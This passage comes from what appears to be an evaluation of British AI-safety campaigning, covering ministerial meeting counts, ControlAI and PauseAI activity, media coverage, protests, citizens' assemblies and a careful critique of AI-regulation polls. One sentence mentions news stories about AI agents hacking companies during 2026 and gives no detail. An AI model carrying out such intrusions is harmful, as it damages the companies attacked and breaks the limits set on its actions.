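The same comparison includes a count of ministers' meetings, based on government disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. AI companies and others classed as "pro-AI" had at least 530 AI-related meetings with ministers, compared with about one for ControlAI.

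At the science department, which then led on AI, the industry had 314 of 350 such meetings, or about five a week. The paper gives the ratio of industry to other voices there as 8.7 to 1. This fits the 36 remaining meetings, but elsewhere the paper gives a count of only 28 non-industry voices, which would make the ratio about 11 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37 meetings.

lgonza and the co-author give several caveats. Ministers meet companies as part of their job, so a meeting is not evidence of undue influence. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose, so the comparison is not like for like. The count is also a lower bound, since it leaves out informal contacts and meetings with special advisers.

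The figures also don't show what people discussed. A meeting about where to build a data centre counts the same as one about stopping an AI bill, and some companies have asked for regulation. Still, the imbalance is too large to result only from how meetings are classified, and it doesn't seem limited to Britain. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that in 2023 the industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did.

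### What people in the field think is missing

In mid-2025, BlueDot Impact, which runs the courses on AI safety, asked about 30 people what the field lacked. They came from think tanks, research groups and campaigns, mostly in the UK. Its *AI safety advocacy* reports that nearly every organisation wanted more work aimed at the public. Several people thought politicians had little reason to act because voters were worried about AI but did not treat it as a priority.

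Many of the complaints were about the message. Interviewees said that campaigners talked almost entirely about what they wanted to prevent, which could leave people feeling helpless. They suggested presenting safety as a way to get the benefits of AI, and avoiding terms such as "artificial superintelligence". ControlAI has done nearly the opposite, and about half of the politicians it briefed signed. Its success is some evidence against the advice, at least for politicians in private meetings, where there is time to explain unfamiliar terms. It is weaker evidence about how voters would respond.

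The interviewees disagreed sharply about a UK AI bill. Some saw it as a rare opportunity, while others doubted that it would influence regulation in the United States or worried that forcing it through could jeopardise AISI's privileged access to AI models.

Interviewees also described poor co-ordination. Organisations mostly kept in touch through group chats, monthly meetings and chance conversations, so one might pay for an expensive poll that others never heard about. One interviewee said that incompatible demands made the government feel civil society could not agree on what it wanted, which made it easier to do nothing. An evaluation of a single organisation would miss this problem, because a campaign can meet all its targets while making another group's harder to reach.

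The interviews are a useful record of what insiders thought, but nobody measured whether more public campaigning would work. People who work on AI safety were always likely to say that the field needs more people, and BlueDot trains people to work in it. Most of ControlAI's results in Parliament came after the interviews.

### What a stronger evaluation would need

The most convincing test of briefings would be an experiment. ControlAI could draw lots to decide which newly elected MPs to invite in the first six months after an election and which to invite later. The evaluator would compare all the invited MPs, including those who never replied, with those still waiting, because MPs who accept are probably more interested to begin with.

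The evaluator should also measure something that ControlAI does not ask for in the meeting, such as written questions to ministers or votes on another organisation's amendment. Otherwise the experiment might show only that some people sign when asked. Because MPs talk to each other, those still waiting would hear about the campaign, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience tries to influence a few large decisions, so an experiment would not work. An evaluator would instead need early drafts and interviews with officials, including some who rejected the centre's advice. The centre could also publish a list each January of the policies it hopes to change, and report on all of them at the end of the year. This would cost little and would stop the centre from choosing afterwards which results to count as successes.

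A better comparison of campaigns would cover the same period after each launch and count the same kind of politician. It would include campaigns that collected many signatures and then failed, since a sample of successes cannot show how often signatures lead to laws. It would also need each campaign's full budget. ControlAI's three parliamentary staff relied on colleagues who wrote material and ran the website. Counting all 9 to 15 employees reduces its rate from 31 signatures per person per year to between 6 and 10. On the same basis, the People's Pledge, with four to six staff in total, gained between 15 and 22.

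## News coverage, video, public events and protest

Campaigners can brief parliamentarians one at a time, but they need news coverage, videos, public events or protests to reach the public. They measure the success of these channels by counting articles, views, participants and marchers respectively, so the totals are not comparable.

### How a message becomes a news story

A press release gives journalists a free, ready-made account of an event, with figures and quotations they can reuse. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) announced that more than 300 people had marched past the offices of AI companies in London. That November, a Turkish broadcaster's report on another march repeated the release's sentence about the February crowd, route and demand almost word for word (News, *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). The Turkish newspaper Yeni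 Şafak used most of the same sentence in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The crowd figure in both reports matches the organiser's, though someone who read both might think that each outlet had made its own count.

Organisations can also give journalists something to report. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, links to a TIME article about a poll on AI law and a Guardian article about parliamentarians who want regulation. Editors can turn a poll result or a list of well-known names into a headline much more easily than a long policy paper. ControlAI also briefs journalists on superintelligence, so they have someone to ring when AI is in the news.

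An opinion article lets an organisation make its whole argument without an opponent's reply. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI developers themselves thought superintelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade". About a week later, Miotti wrote for LBC that the public outcry was "a prime opportunity" to start prohibiting superintelligence, and that more than 70 parliamentarians had called for a ban three days after Coxon's warning. Their letter was dated 11 September, so the warning must have come on about the day Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill, and it is hard to say how many signed because of Coxon. ControlAI already had a bill and a list of sympathetic politicians when Coxon resigned, though it did not cause his resignation.

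Warnings can also change as journalists repeat them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, or by 2036. Miotti quotes Coxon as giving an earlier date but no percentage. A local London paper then wrote of "a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade" (Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). The reporter seems to have combined the two warnings, which brought Hubinger's estimate forward by about six years.

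### Who speaks in the British press

In 2018, companies set much of the agenda in British reporting on AI. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of coverage in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior staff. Academic sources were just over half as common as industry sources, and government sources were a sixth as common.

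The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes the one-third figure as a share of individual sources rather than of articles. The distinction matters because a few people can appear in many articles, and Elon Musk alone featured in 12% of them.

The Oxford summary has no separate figure for non-profits. Researchers from FHI or the Cambridge centres would probably have counted as academics, so the academic share may include some people who were warning about extreme risks. The study also found that left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination, biased algorithms and privacy, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics. An organisation concerned with unfair benefit decisions would have fitted easily into left-leaning coverage, but extinction risk did not obviously fit the emphasis of either group.

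These percentages are too old to describe coverage in 2026. ChatGPT, ControlAI and PauseAI UK did not exist in 2018, and the summer's security incidents gave reporters a reason other than product launches to write about AI companies. A new study would need to count non-profits separately and record what they were quoted about. Simple counts, such as the 18 pieces in ControlAI's impact report, do not distinguish between a campaigner who gets one sentence at the end of a story about a new phone and an institute whose report is the story, although the institute has achieved much more.

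### Video

Video gives organisations more time to explain an unfamiliar idea. ControlAI offers a short introductory film and helps online creators make their own material about superintelligence. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, also makes films about AI. ControlAI says it informs "millions of people", but its home page doesn't give separate figures for each country or for video.

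Viewing time per pound is a better measure of a film than views. Suppose a film costs £50,000 and people play it a million times. If they watch for four minutes on average, the total is 4 million minutes, or 80 per pound. If most leave early and the average is 30 seconds, the film gets only 10 minutes per pound. A campaign that wants to influence Parliament should also leave out viewers abroad. If one viewer in ten lives in Britain, even the four-minute average gives only 8 minutes of viewing in Britain per pound.

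Neither measure shows that anyone changed their mind. People who choose a long film about extinction may already be worried about it, and others may watch to the end because they find it ridiculous. Many may come for a presenter they like and pay little attention to the subject. To measure the film's effect, a researcher would have to compare its viewers with similar people who had not seen it.

### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

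In the week of the Bletchley summit in 2023, the AI Fringe held public events in London and elsewhere in the UK. Its partners included campaigners, universities and companies such as Google DeepMind. The civil society contributors afterwards published a paper arguing that voluntary codes like those proposed at the summit do not make companies put safety first. They asked for an Act of Parliament that would let regulators demand information and enforce their decisions.

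Connected by Data organised a People's Panel on AI at the Fringe, with support from the Ada Lovelace Institute and others. The panel brought together 11 members of the public from across the country. Over four days they went to sessions at the British Library, talked to experts, tried AI tools and discussed what they had learned with professional facilitators.

The panel made seven recommendations, including a role for citizens in governing AI, both in the UK and through a new global body. It also wanted training for workers affected by AI, perhaps paid for by employers, and something like an aircraft's black box, which investigators could open when an AI system went wrong. Members asked why the UK was not making stronger laws, as the European Union was, and one said, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?"

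None of the seven recommendations mentions extinction. The members were more concerned about social media, jobs and education. These may be the things most people care about once they have had time to think. The programme may also have steered the panel towards them, since the organisers had set up the Fringe to broaden the debate beyond the most advanced models. The organisers call the group representative, but it had only 11 members.

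A facilitator reported that several members left less afraid of AI and more confident that they could challenge bad uses of it. This was only an impression, but it conflicts with campaigners' common belief that people become more alarmed as they learn more about AI. Whether they do presumably depends a good deal on what they learn.

The Fringe's organisers were encouraged that the government's response to the white paper consultation covered bias, privacy and skills. But people had been raising these subjects for years, so their inclusion is weak evidence that ministers had listened to the Fringe, and even weaker evidence that they had listened to the panel.

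### Later public deliberation

An official body has more reason to use public advice that it requested. In June 2026 the medicines regulator published research for a national commission on AI in healthcare. The Health Foundation, a charity, ran a series of discussions with members of the public for this research. Contributors wanted regulators to keep checking AI tools after doctors start using them, and members of the public expected human oversight. The commission's chair promised that the research would "directly influence" its recommendations (MHRA (2026)). But clinicians and companies also gave evidence, so it will be hard to attribute any particular rule to the public discussions.

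Government-supported exercises can also be slow. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a public dialogue by the research company Ipsos. The research ended in March 2025, and the report came out ten months later with a notice that its findings did not represent government policy.

Several organisations want a more permanent arrangement. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing citizens' assembly, whose members would be chosen at random to reflect the population. The recommendation came from an assembly of stakeholders. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to include citizens' assemblies in international negotiations. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and the Ada Lovelace Institute supports the campaign.

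In *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug, a British campaign group founded in late 2025, asks the government to pay for assemblies of randomly chosen people and carry out whatever they decide. The argument for this is that the members do not have to seek re-election or please a company, and they get time to study the subject. But voters cannot remove them if they decide badly, and the people who choose the expert speakers can influence the result. Pull the Plug also says it will set up an assembly itself if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists. It would then have to show that it had not picked the speakers to suit its own demands.

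There is little sign of popular demand for a binding citizens' assembly on AI. A petition to Parliament for one closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). Most people had probably never heard of the petition, so the low count doesn't show that they opposed the idea.

### Protests in London

Two people took part in PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. They were Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who is now the group's director. Later protests were much larger.

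| Date | Place | Organisers' figure | Press report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind's office | 2 | None |
| 30 June 2025 | Google DeepMind's office | More than 100 expected | A few dozen |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, past several AI companies | More than 300, or 500 over the whole day | About 300 at the peak |
| 15 September 2026 | Downing Street | None | No figure |
| 21 November 2026 | From near the BBC to Downing Street | None | Hundreds |

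The forecast for June 2025 comes from Foot, in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the event as the group's biggest yet, which may be true, though only a few dozen people came. The press figures for that protest and the February march come from *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* in Transformer, whose reporter attended the march. The total of 500 comes from Pull the Plug and includes people at a discussion held afterwards.

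In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group says that attendance has doubled about every seven months. The growth from a few dozen to 300 in eight months was faster, but Pull the Plug and other organisations helped bring people to the second event. If attendance had then doubled every seven months, about 700 people would have marched in November. The reported turnout of "hundreds" is consistent with both 700 and no growth.

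People came to the February march for different reasons. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while illustrators complained that AI companies were copying their work. Many marchers brought up data centres and the water they use. A lecturer who had won a class action against Apple spoke about the power of technology companies and hardly mentioned AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer that campaigners did not have to choose between present and future harms.

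A broad coalition brings in more people but makes it harder to say what they want. PauseAI had asked the heads of the three leading AI companies to support a pause in principle, meaning that they would stop if everyone else did and independent auditors could check. Two years after first making the request, PauseAI told supporters that it had won over one of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. But Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023, when a PauseAI protest in London consisted of two people, so he may well have reached his view without the group's help.

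In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot. The sign-ups followed the stories about AI agents hacking companies and the warnings from inside Anthropic. Miller said that the group had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The news was clearly the main cause, but worried people could join only because the campaign already existed. The sign-up figure does not show how many of the new supporters stayed, and "hundreds" marched two months later.

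Some protesters address AI companies' staff as much as the public. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office. In a statement included in *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked the company's managers and employees to do everything they could to stop the race to build more powerful AI.

### The letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI's complaint against Google DeepMind was more specific than its call for a pause. At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to test its models rigorously, consider the results of independent tests "as appropriate", and be open about the process. PauseAI says experts found no testing report when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In an open letter that year, British parliamentarians similarly accused the company of failing to keep its safety commitments.

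Google DeepMind later gave AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release. *One year of PauseAI UK* credits the letter with at least part of this. The claim is plausible because the letter named one company and one set of promises, and the company then did something close to what its critics wanted. A company may also find it easier to keep an old promise than to make a new one under pressure.

But the leading companies had promised in 2023 to give the government access to their models, and AISI had become much better at testing them by the time Gemini 3 Pro was ready. If Google DeepMind and AISI had agreed on the test before the letter, or if AISI had tested earlier Gemini models in the same way, the letter probably made little difference. The 2023 commitment also included the words "as appropriate", which leave Google plenty of room to argue that it never broke the promise.

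### Whether alarming coverage advertises the products

One objection to this publicity is that it helps AI companies. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot's successor might end the world, readers may conclude that the chatbot is very powerful and that its maker is worth investing in. Reuters Institute researchers found that British journalists in 2018 already tended to create an expectation of "a collective of technologies capable of solving nearly any problem". A warning of catastrophe can reinforce that expectation, since both depend on the technology being extraordinarily capable.

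Campaigners can reply that they are unlikely to be promoting the product when they are asking governments to forbid it. Businesses at the AI Fringe did not seem to think that fear was good for them either. In their part of its paper, they wanted the government to move the discussion away from "hype and doom" and to present AI as "an evolutionary tool rather than a revolutionary force". They thought that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from the effects people already notice. However, not all of these contributors developed advanced models, and a start-up selling office software has less to gain than OpenAI from a reputation for making dangerously powerful technology.

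The September sign-ups also suggest that frightening news can turn people against the companies. The same news could still have impressed investors, who are a different audience from the people who join PauseAI.

The objection is strongest when a company head supplies the warning and the story includes nothing about regulation. It is weaker when the story covers an actual event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, or when a campaigner explains which law could prevent a repeat. ControlAI finds the problem harder to avoid than the Ada Lovelace Institute. It tells the public that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and cites the companies' chief executives on the danger. So to persuade people that a ban is urgent, it also has to persuade them that the companies might soon succeed.

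## Surveys of what the British public thinks about AI

Non-profits commission surveys to learn what people think about AI, then use the results to argue that voters support their positions. A well-run survey can serve both purposes, but the organisation paying for it chooses the questions, when to publish and which result to put in the headline. It therefore helps to compare its findings with polls that campaigners didn't fund.

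### Surveys as publicity

On 25 March 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published the second of two large surveys. The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), quotes an associate director contrasting the government's "current inaction" on legislation with "a growing desire for regulation". The institute's full report, *How do people feel about AI?*, is more cautious, calling comparisons between the two surveys "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time". The press release omits this warning.

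In December 2025 the institute published a separate poll of 1,928 adults. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers and 84% feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies before the public interest. Hersey (2025) notes in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the results appeared a day after the technology minister had in effect dismissed an overarching AI bill. Parker then used the poll in her article calling for binding rules.

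Campaigners on narrower subjects also commission polls. In one commissioned by the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse material online, four in five UK adults wanted compulsory testing of AI products for harm before release (Figueiredo, 2026, *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*).

Organisations can use similar findings to argue for different policies. Ipsos polling for the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* found that 39% of UK adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity. The Tony Blair Institute wants Britain to adopt AI faster, so it treats this as a problem of trust for the government to solve. The Ada Lovelace Institute treats similar distrust as a reason for new laws. Helen Margetts, who commented on the second Ada Lovelace Institute survey for the Alan Turing Institute, also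 co-wrote the Tony Blair Institute's report, according to the Oxford Internet Institute.

Each organisation also chooses what its surveys cover, and so collects evidence of public support mainly for its own priorities. The two Ada surveys cover particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition by the police or decisions on welfare benefits, and do not measure fear of extinction. ControlAI's polls cover superintelligence.

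### The two Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing surveys

The first survey, *How do people feel about AI?* by the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, took place just before AI became a popular subject. Kantar, a research company, began the interviews about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. NatCen, a social research organisation, carried out the second survey two years later.

| | First survey | Second survey |
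|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | November–December 2022 | 25 October–24 November 2024 |
| Adults living in | Great Britain | United Kingdom |
| Respondents | 4,010 | 3,513 |
| Uses of AI covered | 17, of which each person saw nine | 8, all seen by everyone |
| Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 62% | 72% |
| Procedures for appealing against AI decisions would do so | 59% | 65% |
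| Concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits | 44% | 59% |
| An independent regulator should be responsible for safe use | 41% | 58% |

The best-known result is the rise from 62% to 72% in the share of respondents who said legal rules would make them more comfortable with AI. Respondents could choose as many options as they liked from a list. In the first survey, this option described legal rules that would ban some uses of AI and give guidance on the rest. Someone who thought existing laws were good enough could have chosen it, so choosing it did not necessarily mean asking for an AI bill.

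Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rise. For two random samples, the standard error of the difference between two shares is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 4,010 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513) ≈ 0.0108,

or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.1 points, so the true rise would be somewhere between 8 and 12 points if the surveys had no other source of error.

NatCen deliberately interviewed extra people from groups that surveys often miss, including Black and Asian people and people on low incomes, then gave their answers less weight so that the sample matched the population. Unequal weights make a sample less precise than its size suggests, which is called a design effect. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights' *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,911 adults, also included extra people from some groups. Its stated margin of error is 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for a simple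 random sample of that size. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives a design effect of about 2.2. If both Ada surveys had a design effect that large, the margin on the ten-point rise would grow from 2.1 to 3.1 points. The design effect would have to exceed 20 before chance became a plausible explanation for the rise.

The second survey included Northern Ireland and the first did not, but this barely affects the comparison because only about 4% of the second survey's respondents lived there. Even if all of them had chosen laws and regulations, the figure for the rest of the UK would still have been nearly 71%.

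A more serious difficulty is that people also chose other items on the list more often. Procedures for appealing, for example, gained six points. People may have wanted every kind of protection more than before, or members of NatCen's panel may tick more boxes than members of Kantar's. The increase specific to laws and regulations may be only about four points.

The apparent rise in support for an independent regulator, from 41% to 58%, is harder to trust, because NatCen probably let people choose more responsible bodies in the second survey, which would raise the figure for almost every option. The first survey allowed at most two choices, which limits the total across all options to 200%. In the second, the independent regulator and the AI companies each got 58%, while in England alone 35% chose international standards bodies and 30% a committee with citizen members. These four options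 already add up to about 180%, without counting the government, scientists or the organisations that use AI.

Concern rose for all six uses of AI that appeared in both the 2022 and 2024 surveys, while the share of people who saw benefits stayed roughly the same. Concern about AI in welfare decisions rose by 15 percentage points, although the share who had heard of this use barely changed, from 19% to 18%. Most of those who became worried were probably applying a growing unease about AI in general rather than reacting to news about welfare software, which suggests that the rise owed little to campaigns about AI in welfare.

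### Random samples and volunteer panels

Both Ada surveys used probability samples, in which each person has a known chance of selection. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes its panel as probability-based. NatCen recruits the members at random, and 62% of the 5,650 invited to this survey took part. That rate is high, but it does not count people who had earlier declined to join the panel.

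Most newspaper polls use opt-in panels instead. People volunteer to answer surveys online, usually for a small reward, and the company weights the answers to match the population. YouGov, for example, adjusts for age, gender, education, region and social grade. Opt-in panels are much cheaper and can produce results overnight. But weighting can correct only for characteristics that the company has measured. People who enjoy answering online surveys may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, which could skew the results of polls about AI.

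Online surveys leave out people who do not use the internet, but this has little effect on national figures. NatCen interviewed 222 people, about 6% of its sample, by telephone because they were not online or preferred to talk. If their opinions differed from everyone else's by 20 percentage points, leaving them out would change the overall figure by about one point. The omission matters more in studies of people with few digital skills, 41% of whom thought that systems like ChatGPT could be beneficial, compared with 63% of all adults.

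The margin of error reported with an online poll does not account for differences between the volunteers who answer and the rest of the population. In September 2026 the polling company Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for the news outlet Politico. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the margin as 2.2 points, which is what the formula produces for 2,000 people chosen at random. Any such differences would make the real error larger, by an amount that cannot be calculated from the sample size.

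An opt-in panel can still be adequate for measuring change. If a company asks the same question in the same way each time, and its panel is always five points too cautious about AI, subtracting one result from another removes the bias. A long series from one company may therefore show the direction of opinion better than two excellent surveys by different companies.

### How the question changes the answer

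Most British polls on AI regulation find majority support for it, but the size of the majority depends heavily on exactly what respondents were asked to agree to.

| Proposal | Support | Commissioned by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent AI regulator with powers of enforcement | 89% | Ada Lovelace Institute | 2025 |
| AISI as a regulator | 74% | ControlAI | 2025 |
| "Halting the quick development of superintelligence" | 73% | ControlAI | 2025 |
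| Licences for AI developers | 71% | ControlAI | 2025 |
| More regulation of AI | 69% | LBC | September 2026 |
| Close regulation of AI companies, even if it slows development | About two-thirds | King's College London | April 2026 |
| Letting the country fall behind in return for safer AI | About 53% | Politico | September 2026 |
| Pausing the most powerful systems until safeguards are stronger | 37% | LBC | September 2026 |
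| Stopping development altogether | 18% | LBC | September 2026 |

An independent regulator is hard to object to when the question mentions no downside. King's College London mentioned one in its question, and support was more than 20 points lower. The question asked for Politico included a more alarming downside, and barely half the British respondents accepted it. Different companies asked these questions at different times, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. But the order of the results is what one would expect if people want safety and are less sure how much they would give up for it.

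ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) presents YouGov figures as overwhelming support for ControlAI's proposals, but its description of the main result is ambiguous. "Halting the quick development of superintelligence" could mean forbidding superintelligence or only preventing a rush to build it. Someone content with a slower pace could agree, although Miotti, ControlAI's founder, rejects a mere slowdown. The 73% figure is good evidence that people do not want companies to race towards superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that they would support the life sentences in ControlAI's bill.

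Opinium's poll for LBC is a useful check because it distinguished between a pause and a complete stop. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that 37% wanted a pause and 18% wanted to stop, or 55% together. This is lower than ControlAI's 73%, even though Opinium asked after a summer of security incidents and a series of warnings from inside the industry. If wording made no difference, the later poll should probably have found more support for stopping. However, LBC's question covered "the most powerful AI systems", and people may be more willing to forbid a hypothetical superintelligence than a product they could be using next year.

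YouGov runs polls for ControlAI and also publishes its own surveys, so a sponsored poll and an independent one may find respondents in the same way. The sponsor's main advantage is choosing which questions to ask and which answers to publicise.

### What people worry about most

British people mostly mention everyday harms from AI when they aren't prompted about superintelligence. In June 2026, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) asked adults how AI might affect their own lives. The most common negative answers were difficulty telling whether news is fake (81%), use of personal data without consent (77%) and a greater chance of cybercrime (63%). About 41% thought AI could have no positive impact on their lives. Because the question was about their own lives, people may have thought less about extinction than if it had been about the world.

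Jobs are the other large worry. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected civil unrest. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* adds that 41% were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it. Opinium did the fieldwork between 16 and 22 April, according to King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, so many people were already afraid of AI months before that summer's incidents made the news.

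*More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that 31% of the 2,000 people in the King's survey neither agreed nor disagreed that AI was positive for humanity, while 24% agreed and 39% disagreed. Campaigns presumably have the most to gain among the undecided group, whose answers could also be the most affected by slight changes in a question's wording.

People who worry about AI may also not want the government to put it first. In the ONS survey, 88% named the cost of living as an important issue facing the country, 78% the NHS and 70% the economy. A minister could accept the polls on AI regulation and still conclude that AI will decide few votes.

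### Whether opinion moved

A single poll cannot show a change in opinion, and Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable surveys on AI are rare. YouGov runs the best British series on extinction, without a campaign sponsor. It asks people to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list, choosing up to three.

YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose robots or AI from a list of causes in 2016. The share was 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause on the list had gained. Most of the rise almost certainly came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The latest survey probably took place around May 2023, after the American open letter calling for a pause but possibly before the statement at the end of that month comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

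Even then, AI was far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). Although AI had moved up the list of dangers, people were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetimes.

On another question in the same series, by contrast, the share who wanted the government to make realistic plans for threats from robots and AI reached 64% in 2023. YouGov reports that this was 20 points more than in 2022 and 37 more than in 2016, which implies about 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Nearly half of the increase came before ChatGPT, when the Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centres were among the few organisations warning about AI. Their ideas may have been slowly spreading, but the COVID-19 pandemic could equally explain this earlier rise, because it gave people a good reason to want plans for every kind of disaster. If support for planning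 against meteorites rose just as much between 2016 and 2022, the pandemic is the better explanation.

The extinction figure does not seem to have kept rising after 2023. YouGov's later comparison, *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, found that between 9% and 16% of people, depending on the country, put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. Britain was presumably one of the English-speaking countries, so its share would have fallen from 17% by between one and eight percentage points.

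In December 2025, however, 75% of British adults told YouGov that they were concerned AI could eventually threaten humanity, 29% of them "very" concerned. The two results are compatible, because a person can be fairly worried about AI while thinking that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to wipe out humanity. When a question allows only three choices, the share choosing AI can also fall because people have become more afraid of a war.

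The next clear shift in opinion came in September 2026. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week when several people in the industry gave public warnings. In LBC's poll, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings, though most of them had only cut down. Opinium's Priya Minhas thought warnings from inside the AI industry were "cutting through" and affecting behaviour as well as attitudes.

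People are not very good at identifying why they changed a habit, though, and LBC's question had supplied a reason. Two months earlier, King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) had found that 42% were deliberately limiting their use of AI, largely for privacy and security reasons, so some of LBC's respondents may have been cutting down before they heard any of the September warnings. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half the population still used AI every week in October.

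Distrust of AI companies was also widespread by then. Three in five people were not fans of the big AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). This result concerns the companies' reputation, and someone can dislike a company over its taxes or its treatment of artists without thinking that its products could be deadly.

News organisations and pollsters also tend to ask about extinction when it is in the headlines. On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, YouGov's daily question was *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life is realistic?* (2026). Public First began its survey for Politico three days later. Polls taken at such times measure opinion near its peak, and only repeat polls in quieter months could show how much of the worry lasts.

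### The Seismic Foundation's figures

According to a claim repeated on an online forum, the Seismic Foundation, a communications organisation, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36%. If true, this would be an exception to the rising concern found in other surveys. It would also be a setback for campaigners, many of whom talk about loss of control more than any other danger.

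Sampling error could not explain the supposed 31-point fall. Even if each survey had only 500 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about 6 points. Either opinion fell sharply or the two figures measure different things.

The second possibility is easy to believe. One question might have asked whether people were concerned at all, and the other which dangers concerned them most. The figures might also describe different countries, or a particular audience of interest to the foundation. YouGov's own figures are as high as 75% when people say how concerned they are, but 16% or less when they choose three causes of extinction from a list. That difference reflects the questions asked rather than a fall in concern.

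The Ada surveys found that concern had risen about every use of AI they measured twice, and YouGov found worry increasing in September 2026. Concern about loss of control may still have declined for a while after 2023, as concern about extinction perhaps did in YouGov's polling. But a halving of concern about loss of control could outweigh these results only if it were measured by two surveys that asked comparable samples the same question.

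### Why a trend cannot credit the non-profits

The largest changes in opinion are hard to credit to the organisations because of their timing. The ten-point jump in YouGov's extinction series came by mid-2023, when ChatGPT had become famous and American groups had organised the best-known warning letter. ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians in November 2024, as interviewing for the second Ada survey was ending, so ControlAI's parliamentary campaign cannot explain the rise from 62% to 72%.

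The events of 2026 overlap much more with the campaigns, which makes their effects harder to separate. In September, ControlAI, PauseAI UK, the newspapers and several AI company employees were all talking about extinction, and a national poll measures only their combined effect. Opinium attributed the change to the industry employees, but its poll could not separate their influence from that of campaigners who repeated their words on the radio.

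Worry about jobs may also have contributed to public support for AI regulation. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54% of UK adults were worried about employment in July 2026, 13 points more than a year earlier, and that one in three thought AI could put their own job at risk. People who fear redundancy have a reason to favour AI regulation even if they have never heard of ControlAI.

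Comparisons with other countries give limited evidence about whether campaigns have changed British opinion. If they had transformed it, Britain should stand out from countries where campaigners are weaker. In Politico's poll, support for a pause in developing more powerful AI ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% across the six countries, including Britain. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* reports that about 53% of Britons and Canadians were willing to let their country fall behind for the sake of safety, compared with 42.6% of the French. But Canada has had no campaign like ControlAI's in Westminster, so that campaign is not an obvious reason for the British figure.

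This comparison is imperfect because campaigners work in several of these countries, and the British public might have been less worried than the others to begin with. A fairer test would ask the same question in each country and compare how much opinion changed over the same period.

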